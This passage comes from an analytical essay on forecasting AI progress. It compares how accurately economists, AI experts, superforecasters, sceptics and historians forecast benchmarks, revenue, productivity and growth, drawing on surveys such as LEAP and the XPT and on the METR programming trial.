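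| Forecast | Own uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about AI progress | Disagreement about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. For growth in 2030, about 98 per cent of the disagreement is about the effects of AI and 2 per cent is about how fast AI will progress.

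The paper's figures imply that economists on average expect growth to be about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise. An economist at the lower quartile gives rapid progress a 6.7 per cent chance, and one at the upper quartile gives it 20 per cent. That 13-point difference changes the overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 points, which is why the figures in the last column are so small.

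The method understates disagreement about AI progress because it treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. An economist who gives the slow scenario a 60 per cent chance and one who gives it 17 per cent disagree a good deal about AI. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 points, so this disagreement could move the two economists' overall forecasts about a quarter of a point apart. The method counts that gap as disagreement about economics, but the gap is small compared with the full point between the upper and lower quartiles of economists' overall forecasts.

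Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who assume "rapid progress" may have different AI systems in mind, for instance if one doubts that robots will keep up with software. They think this matters little, because participants' written explanations showed that they interpreted the scenarios fairly consistently.

These results apply to growth, employment and similar outcomes. Disagreement about AI progress would matter far more for a question about a benchmark score. Individual uncertainty matters less in LEAP, where it accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in experts' forecasts and disagreement between experts accounts for the other 51 per cent.

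### Asking what the panel will say

LEAP's first survey used similar scenarios, but respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The report initially presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23 per cent, as the experts' probability that this scenario would best match reality.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objects that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Bouchard imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51 per cent likely should answer about 100 per cent, and someone who thinks it is 49 per cent likely should answer about 0 per cent.

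The pseudonymous writer titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. To adapt one of the post's examples, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't. The average share this expert expects is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 per cent, which is the best answer under the squared-error scoring LEAP used here. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer is 20 per cent. Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question.

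The institute had changed its wording by early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of LEAP's members will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question itself, because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without an agreed way of deciding whether it happened. They also argued that the report's main findings didn't depend on this question, and titotal accepted that the error didn't invalidate the other results.

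The wording also makes people look more alike than they are, which is a drawback when comparing professions. If two experts shared the expectations above about how members will vote, but gave rapid progress a 5 and a 50 per cent chance, their answers would be 23.5 and 55 per cent, so a gap of 45 points would shrink to 31.5. At most three of the 14 questions in LEAP's comparison of professions had this form, so the comparison largely holds. Karger and colleagues also asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose, though they asked for probabilities. If the same shrinkage affected their economists' answers, disagreement about AI progress would account for about 0.6 per cent of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030 instead of 0.3.

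Bouchard had earlier objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, so respondents might have taken it as a baseline and adjusted their other answers upwards. A co-author of the report replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Either way, a reference point that everyone sees can pull different professions towards the same answer, as the chart may have done in Chen's experiment. Karger and colleagues raise the same possibility about the historical data on their survey pages.

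### Who declines to take part

Professions might also look alike because of who agrees to take part. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147, about 3 per cent, completed the survey. Compared with those invited, the economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European, and had fewer publications in leading journals. Only two came from the category of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Of the 54 superforecasters invited, 38 took part.

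LEAP has a similar problem, especially with industry. It drew 57 members from a list of 1,640 industry professionals and 96 from a list of 881 policy specialists. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18 per cent of the experts LEAP originally set out to recruit but only 8 per cent of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI risk, made up 14 per cent of the experts LEAP originally sought and 28 per cent of those who answered.

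Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and their main results barely changed. However, they used unweighted answers to test for differences between professions. If people from one movement are over-represented in several professions, those professions may look more alike than they are. Reweighting also can't recover the views of people who think differently from those who answered. An engineer who expects superhuman AI within two years and a sceptic who considers such forecasts worthless may both see no point in a three-year survey. LEAP's finding that industry staff are no more optimistic than economists therefore applies to the staff who were willing to join. Two-thirds of its experts also live in North America, so it offers little evidence about opinion elsewhere.

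### Recruiting by view instead of job title

Even if profession accounts for only a small share of the variation in forecasts, it could still matter to a large panel, where most individual differences average out. Its importance depends on how far adding a second profession would move the panel's forecast.

If we treat the medians above as averages, replacing half of a panel of economists with AI specialists would lower its forecast of participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 55.0 to 54.5 per cent. Its forecast of growth under rapid progress would change much more, rising from 3.5 to 4.4 per cent. An organiser who wants to forecast long-run growth in a world of very capable AI therefore has a reason to recruit from both professions. On most other questions, adding the second profession would change the forecast little.

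Recruiting people by their stated views would give the organiser more control. Under rapid progress, the upper and lower quartiles of economists' growth forecasts up to 2030 differ by 1.6 points, four times the largest gap between the groups' medians. Individuals always vary more than group medians do, and some of this variation may come from careless answers or passing moods. From its second year, LEAP plans to repeat earlier questions, which should show whether the same people keep disagreeing in the same direction.

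The organiser also has to ask about the views that affect people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that economists who thought rapid AI progress more likely had only slightly higher growth forecasts than other economists, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped substantially. For a panel on growth or employment, it would be more useful to ask candidates how long firms take to adopt new technology and whether new jobs will replace those lost.

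LEAP members' written explanations show that they used different methods to forecast AI capabilities and use. Many who expected self-driving cars to spread quickly extrapolated from Waymo's service, which was more than doubling each year. Many who expected slow growth argued that the technology needs to be adjusted separately for each city. On FrontierMath, some members extrapolated from recent jumps in the score, while others thought the fastest gains were over. An application form could ask candidates how they would approach one such question, and the organiser could then choose people who use different methods, whatever their profession.

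## Have mixed panels forecast AI progress more accurately?

Some of the AI forecasts made by mixed panels can now be checked against outcomes. The oldest come from the XPT, whose superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. LEAP's forecasts are newer, and many of its questions will stay open for years.

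### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate across the 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. That is roughly the distance between an average forecaster and one at the 57th percentile. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

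Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant to about the 84th percentile. This compares a crowd with one person, so it doesn't show that mixing the two groups helped. A median reduces the effect of individual quirks in any panel, so a panel of superforecasters alone would probably also have beaten its typical member. To show that mixing helped, a panel of 40 people from both groups would have to do better than 40 superforecasters and better than 40 experts.

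The two groups differed much more on AI than on the 38 questions as a whole. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests general academic knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension. The equal mix is the mean of the two groups' probabilities, and the Brier scores treat each result as a yes-no question that resolved yes.

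| Result | Superforecasters (%) | Experts (%) | Equal mix (%) | Brier scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 | 15.35 | 0.823, 0.618, 0.717 |
| MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 | 16.1 | 0.861, 0.563, 0.704 |
| QuALITY | 20.1 | 43.5 | 31.8 | 0.638, 0.319, 0.465 |
| Mathematics olympiad | 2.3 | 8.6 | 5.45 | 0.955, 0.835, 0.894 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 | 17.2 | 0.819, 0.584, 0.695 |

The olympiad question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The equal mix's forecast of 5.45 per cent gets a Brier score of (0.0545 − 1)², or 0.894, which is better than the superforecasters' 0.955 but worse than the experts' 0.835. All three scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored.

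On any single yes-no question, an equal mix of two different forecasts scores between them. The mix can beat both groups only over several questions, and only if each group is closer on some of them. The experts were closer on all four of these results, so the mix could not beat them. It scored 0.695 on average, only 0.007 better than the average of the two groups' scores.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across these AI and climate questions, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts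 more accurate only on AI.

An organiser in 2022 couldn't have known which technology would surge, which is a reasonable argument for including both groups. Superforecasters and experts fell on the same side of the outcome on every one of these questions, so a mixed panel would have done better than the worse group but worse than the better one. On hydrogen, the midpoint of their forecasts missed by $3.50, compared with $3.00 for superforecasters and $4.00 for experts.

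Across the 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of their forecasts seems to have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to many questions being about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions also make it hard for one type of forecaster to stand out, so the near-equal overall scores may be weak evidence of how the groups would compare on a fast-moving subject.

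Extending the trend in AI progress doesn't always give a single forecast, since forecasters in early 2025 had two plausible trends to choose from. Still, an organiser who pays to recruit people from a second profession should compare the panel's forecast with a line drawn through past data, which costs almost nothing to produce.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved XPT questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

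### LEAP's forecasts so far

When LEAP began in 2025, its members had already seen AI progress faster than many earlier forecasts, yet most still underestimated it. The median expert forecast a top FrontierMath score of 75 per cent by the end of 2030, and the public's median forecast was 50 per cent. Todd puts the top score at 40 per cent at the end of 2025, before it rose to 94. The experts' median is therefore at least 19 points too low, and averaging it with the public's median gives a forecast at least 31 points too low.

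But Murphy and colleagues report that 23 per cent of the experts expected a score of at least 90 per cent by 2030. These experts foresaw roughly what happened, though most presumably expected it later. The organisers had already recruited them and didn't need to look in another profession, but the median didn't show how many there were.

The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming test, are harder to judge because sources give different scores. In a LEAP survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a score of 14 per cent on the test's hard problems for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 per cent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says this guarantees that the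 question will resolve at 33 per cent or higher.

A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When LEAP asked the question, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different ones between them. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the median forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two correct answers. The reader concluded that the jump in the best model's score exaggerates the improvement in AI as a whole.

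Todd gives a score of 53 per cent for the end of 2025 but doesn't name the problem set. It may be a different set of 15 problems, since eight correct answers would give 53 per cent, but this is a guess. Either figure is well above what most panel members expected, though a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

LEAP's third measure was the 80 per cent time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the forecasts LEAP collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the starting point was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts,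 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left before the question resolves. Nobody can calculate the final errors yet, but the three medians are so close together that any mixture of the groups would have given almost the same forecast. Todd's forecast of 6 hours was much further from all three medians than they were from one another.

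The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic also passed the superforecasters' $90 billion forecast months early. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion by Todd's account. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may have been too high.

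The experts' answers on mathematics show how easy it would be to give a mixed panel too much credit. According to Todd, the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put a similar question to 277 experts from its four professions in August and September 2025, and they gave a median probability of 60 per cent for 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the result.

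LEAP's mixed panel therefore looks less wrong than the survey of AI researchers. But its members answered about nine months later, and their question also counted AI that "substantially assists" in a solution, which is easier to achieve. Forecasts hardly differed between the panel's professions, so the later date and easier wording are more likely explanations than the mix of professions.

### Superforecasters are not always the cautious group

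By 2026, superforecasters were no longer a consistent counterweight to optimistic AI experts, although the XPT might suggest adding them to a panel for that purpose. The median forecast for when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

Superforecasters' views of AI's wider importance have also moved closer to the experts'. LEAP asked members to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the writer Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap shrank by about half in nine months. A group recruited for its different outlook may have lost much of that difference by the next survey.

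An early date also doesn't always reflect a bullish view of AI progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues against calling this forecast bullish. Many of the superforecasters expected AI to win because of how the comparison works. New AI systems get repeated attempts at questions that are often about weather, sport or finance, and the human score they must beat dates from 2024.

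The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced that several AI models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim because it says the human score is out of date. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection to the old baseline is fair. Even if the claim is right, the models have matched superforecasters rather than outperformed them, and we can't yet use this question to judge which group was closest.

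### A crowd of like-minded people

If forecasters missed AI progress mainly because they lacked diversity, a crowd with similar views should have done badly. In a survey by the newsletter AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

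| Question, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer-use tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

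These people forecast benchmark scores rather well. They were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, where AI had scored higher by the end of 2025 than most LEAP members expected it to score by the end of 2026. The comparison doesn't fairly test a uniform panel against a mixed one, because the dates, forecast ranges and available information differed. But it does show that people who share a worldview can forecast well when that worldview is roughly right for the question.

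The FrontierMath result is also a good example of errors cancelling. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of around 25 per cent, up from a previous best of 2 per cent. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was around 30 per cent below the eventual result, while the median afterwards was around 10 per cent above it. The two groups erred in opposite directions because they had different information when they answered, which no recruiter had planned.

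Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On a leaderboard where scores ran from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second group averaged 0.059, a difference well within chance. Groups with different forecasts and similar accuracy are promising candidates for mixing, although these averages of individual scores don't show how accurate a combined forecast would have been.

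The crowd's least accurate forecast was for revenue. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an outdated number for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Of the 111 respondents who gave a valid 80 per cent confidence interval, only 58 per cent gave one that included the outcome.

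### When economists and machine-learning experts were too optimistic

Forecasters seem too cautious about AI when judged by benchmarks and revenue, but a 2025 METR trial found an equally large error in the other direction, so an organiser can't correct both errors just by recruiting more optimists. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

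Before the results were known, the researchers asked outside experts how AI would change the time programmers took to complete tasks. Economists predicted that tasks would take 39 per cent less time with AI, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent less, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer.

Mixing the two professions would have barely improved accuracy here. Economists missed by 58 percentage points and machine-learning experts by 57, so the average of their forecasts missed by 57.5. The squared error of that average is 3,306.25, compared with a mean of 3,306.5 for the two groups separately.

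The experts had details of the trial's design, the software projects and the programmers' experience with AI, as well as an incentive to be accurate. One possible reason both professions made the same error is that they had read the same research. Earlier studies had found that AI cut the time for programming tasks by 21 or 56 per cent, but those tasks were artificial. Others had found that AI raised output by 14 to 51 per cent, but they used measures such as lines of code, which can rise without any gain in productivity.

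The programmers, who were closer to the work, made the same mistake to a lesser degree. They predicted a saving of 24 per cent, and after finishing they still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent. A panel that weighted programmers, economists and machine-learning experts equally would have predicted a saving of about 34 per cent and been wrong by 53 percentage points.

The trial was small and covered experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent. Even a 2 per cent slowdown is about 40 points from what the two professions predicted, so the experts were almost certainly wrong about this setting, though AI may have affected programmers elsewhere differently.

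In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to reduce task time, by 18 per cent for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable, because some programmers refused to work without AI and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence about the size.

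The original forecasts were still wrong, since the experts were predicting the effect of the tools available in early 2025, but the follow-up suggests that they may also have been too early. A badly mistaken forecast can look reasonable a year later if AI tools keep improving, so an organiser needs to fix the date of a question before scoring anyone.

Self-reports are a poor way to settle the matter. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR is wary of these figures because programmers in its first trial overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any subgroup. They may have learned from the trial, though METR acknowledges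 that they may have overcorrected or may do different work. A panel drawn from any mix of professions could share this error if its members rely on their own and their colleagues' impressions of how much AI has helped them.

### How many separate surprises were there?

Most of these results arguably come from a single event, faster AI progress than expected, so eight misses may be little more informative than one. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of capability.

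The formula for how many independent forecasters a panel is equivalent to also works for questions. There are eight questions here: the XPT's four on AI, and LEAP's on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue. If the errors on any two of them correlate at 0.7, the eight are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.7), or about 1.4 independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.8. These correlations are illustrative, but at any plausible correlation, eight questions are far too few to show that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do. If AI had stalled in 2023, superforecasters would have been more accurate on the same questions.

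The objection has limits. AI Digest's respondents were right about FrontierMath in the same year that they underestimated revenue by almost half, so the revenue boom was at least partly a separate surprise. They also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. And LEAP's members made their forecasts after the XPT's had already proved too low, so the second round of underestimates isn't just a repeat of the first.

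Grouping related questions leaves perhaps four broad surprises on which two kinds of forecaster can be compared: AI capabilities between 2022 and 2025, AI capabilities since then, climate technology, and the programming trial. Both kinds erred in the same direction on all four. If their errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, they would have done so by chance one time in 16, or one time in eight if the two periods of AI progress count as one surprise. This suggests shared bias, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because these cases attracted attention partly for being surprising. If superforecasters had been a little too low on a question and experts a little too high, the panel forecast would have been good and the question would have drawn much less comment.

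## What would sceptics, historians of technology and non-Western experts add?

Experts and superforecasters have erred in the same direction on every broad surprise so far, so an organiser who wants errors to cancel out may have to recruit from outside both groups. Sceptics, historians of technology and experts from outside the West can correct the underestimates of AI capabilities only if their forecasts are higher than the panel's. They would have less to correct on jobs and economic growth.

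### What machine-learning sceptics have predicted

The best-known AI sceptics doubt different things. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, collects cases of AI systems inventing facts or failing at simple reasoning, and argues for combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks systems trained mainly on text can't learn how the physical world works. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, argue mainly that organisations will take decades to make full use of AI, even if the technology improves quickly.

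Some of the sceptics' most famous claims are hard to score. In the March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that making neural networks larger would not produce reliable reasoning, but he set no date or test for that claim. AI systems later passed mathematics and reading tests that the XPT's forecasters had thought they were unlikely to pass. Marcus has since argued that later systems improved partly because developers gave them symbolic tools such as computer code, as he had recommended.

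Marcus had a clearer miss in mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress on unsolved problems. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". If mathematicians confirm the Millennium Prize result of September 2026, Marcus and nearly everyone else will have been badly wrong. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. His forecast would then get a Brier score of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for a forecast of 1 per cent.

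In January 2022, LeCun said on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast that even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. By 2023 chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. One right answer to an example that had become famous doesn't prove a general grasp of physics, though LeCun had chosen the example himself. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use large language models as the central component of an AI system. That prediction remains open until 2030.

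In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that so much of the outcome in these tasks is unpredictable that nobody can do much better than skilled humans. The forecasting prediction has held so far, since even the disputed ForecastBench result shows AI models only matching superforecasters. However, the prediction has no end date, so no result can conclusively confirm it, though a future one could disprove it.

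### Doubt about capability and doubt about diffusion

A person can expect AI to have little economic effect because they think the technology won't work well, or because they think firms will be slow to use it. The two doubts can produce the same number. If a large effect requires some capability, then:

P(large effect) = P(capability) × P(large effect, given the capability)

Suppose Ana thinks the capability has a 30 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 20 per cent chance of having a large effect on GDP. Bola puts these chances at 80 and 7.5 per cent. Both forecast a 6 per cent chance of a large effect, so asking them only about GDP would not reveal their disagreement. If the capability arrives, Ana should raise her forecast to 20 per cent, but Bola only to 7.5 per cent.

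Events up to early 2026 seem to fit Bola's view better. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of firms were actively using AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

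This fits the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. It also fits one of Marcus's predictions for 2025, that AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce and probably less than 5.

The lack of a visible effect from AI is weaker evidence against its impact than it seems, because the economy is noisy. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) finds very little clear impact on the world at large up to mid-2026, with a few exceptions. It puts Anthropic's revenue at 0.037 per cent of the global economy, which is small enough for other events to hide easily. But that revenue had grown from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion, and at the same rate it would exceed world GDP by the end of 2029. Growth will slow before then, but a forecaster can't assume that AI's effects will stay small because they have been small so far.

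The executives don't assume this either. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

The cautious forecasters did worse at predicting how much people would use AI, as distinct from how much it would affect the economy. According to Todd, most members of LEAP expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

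The sceptics were right about growth and jobs, but their forecasts would have improved a panel's only slightly, because most forecasters already agreed with them. Suppose three sceptics had joined the ten FrontierMath forecasters from the beginning and each had said 2 per cent. The mean would have fallen from 20 to about 16 per cent, and its Brier score would have worsened from 0.64 to 0.71. Suppose instead that the same ten people gave a sudden jump in GDP growth a 5 per cent chance, the three sceptics said 1 per cent, and the jump didn't happen. Adding the sceptics would have improved the score only from 0.0025 to 0.0017.

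Recent evidence suggests that even optimists may be too cautious about capabilities. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, call this "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50 per cent. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

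That is a revised forecast, so it doesn't show that anyone was wrong, and it depends on an uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic producing the estimate, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. One sceptic of very rapid AI progress complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the risk of such progress very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

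Sceptics may be most useful for challenging weak evidence, and a panel can take up their objections without averaging in their forecasts. They may also matter more on long-range questions, where panels disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy, though nobody will be able to score those forecasts for decades.

### Forecasting from past technologies

Historians of technology would add evidence about how long earlier inventions took to change everyday life and work. A forecaster can use this evidence by choosing comparable technologies and measuring how long each took to get from invention to wide use, then applying that delay to the new technology and adjusting for known differences.

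Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, compare AI with electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until about 1920.

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who just replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. That meant building a new factory, and many owners waited until the old one wore out.

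American factories were halfway to electrification about 38 years after power stations appeared. If AI spreads at the same pace, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it will reach its halfway point around 2060. The table shows how other comparisons change that date. All years are approximate and refer to the United States.

| Comparison | Start | Halfway point | Delay | Same delay from 2022 |
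|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in factories | 1882 | 1920 | 38 years | 2060 |
| Electricity in homes | 1882 | 1925 | 43 years | 2065 |
| Electricity on farms | 1882 | 1945 | 63 years | 2085 |
| Personal computers in homes | 1981 | 2000 | 19 years | 2041 |
| Smartphones among adults | 2007 | 2013 | 6 years | 2028 |

The forecasts differ by as much as 57 years, and even the three based on electricity differ by as much as 25. A forecaster could defend any of these comparisons. AI is like a smartphone app in that people can start using it in minutes, but if the real gains require firms to reorganise, it is also like factory electrification.

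The starting date is just as open to argument. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, moves the date from the factory comparison from 2060 to 2050. Adjusting for how AI differs from the earlier technology can matter as much as which technology is chosen. With the original starting date, someone who thinks AI will spread twice as fast as electric motors, because firms don't need new buildings, gets 2041, the same year as the personal computer comparison gives.

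It's also unclear how to define the halfway point for AI. Yotzov and colleagues count the firms that use AI, and by that measure it passed halfway within about three years, faster than anything in the table. But executives spent only 1.5 hours a week using it, about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, so measured by their working time, AI in early 2026 looked more like electric motors in 1899.

There seems to be no scored set of AI forecasts by historians of technology, so their accuracy is unknown. The nearest thing to a test is David's own comparison. When economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, he argued that a long delay was normal. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, for about a decade. That is encouraging for the method, but David didn't say when the improvement would come or how large it would be, so his argument can't count as an accurate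 forecast.

Historians would do little to correct the underestimates on benchmarks, because we can learn almost nothing about next year's FrontierMath score from how factories adopted motors. A historian who assumed that capabilities advance as slowly as adoption would make those underestimates worse. On growth and employment, the effect of adding historians would depend on which technologies they compare AI to. Many economists already know the story of the dynamo, so a historian who relies on it may repeat what the economists would have said. Someone who studies technologies that spread quickly, or never spread, would be more likely to make different errors from the economists.

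Before each historian calculates a year, an organiser could ask them to state the comparison, starting date and adjustment they will use. The panel would then see which of these choices causes a disagreement, because it can't tell from the final dates alone.

### Where AI researchers studied

Experts outside the West may know what American forecasters miss, such as how well AI works in local languages, what Chinese companies are building, or whether firms in Lagos have reliable electricity. Their knowledge matters most for questions about worldwide adoption. Yotzov and colleagues' evidence of small effects, for instance, comes from four rich countries.

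The best evidence on regional differences comes from surveys that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. The project asks researchers when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected this in 30 years, and those who took it in North America expected it in 74.

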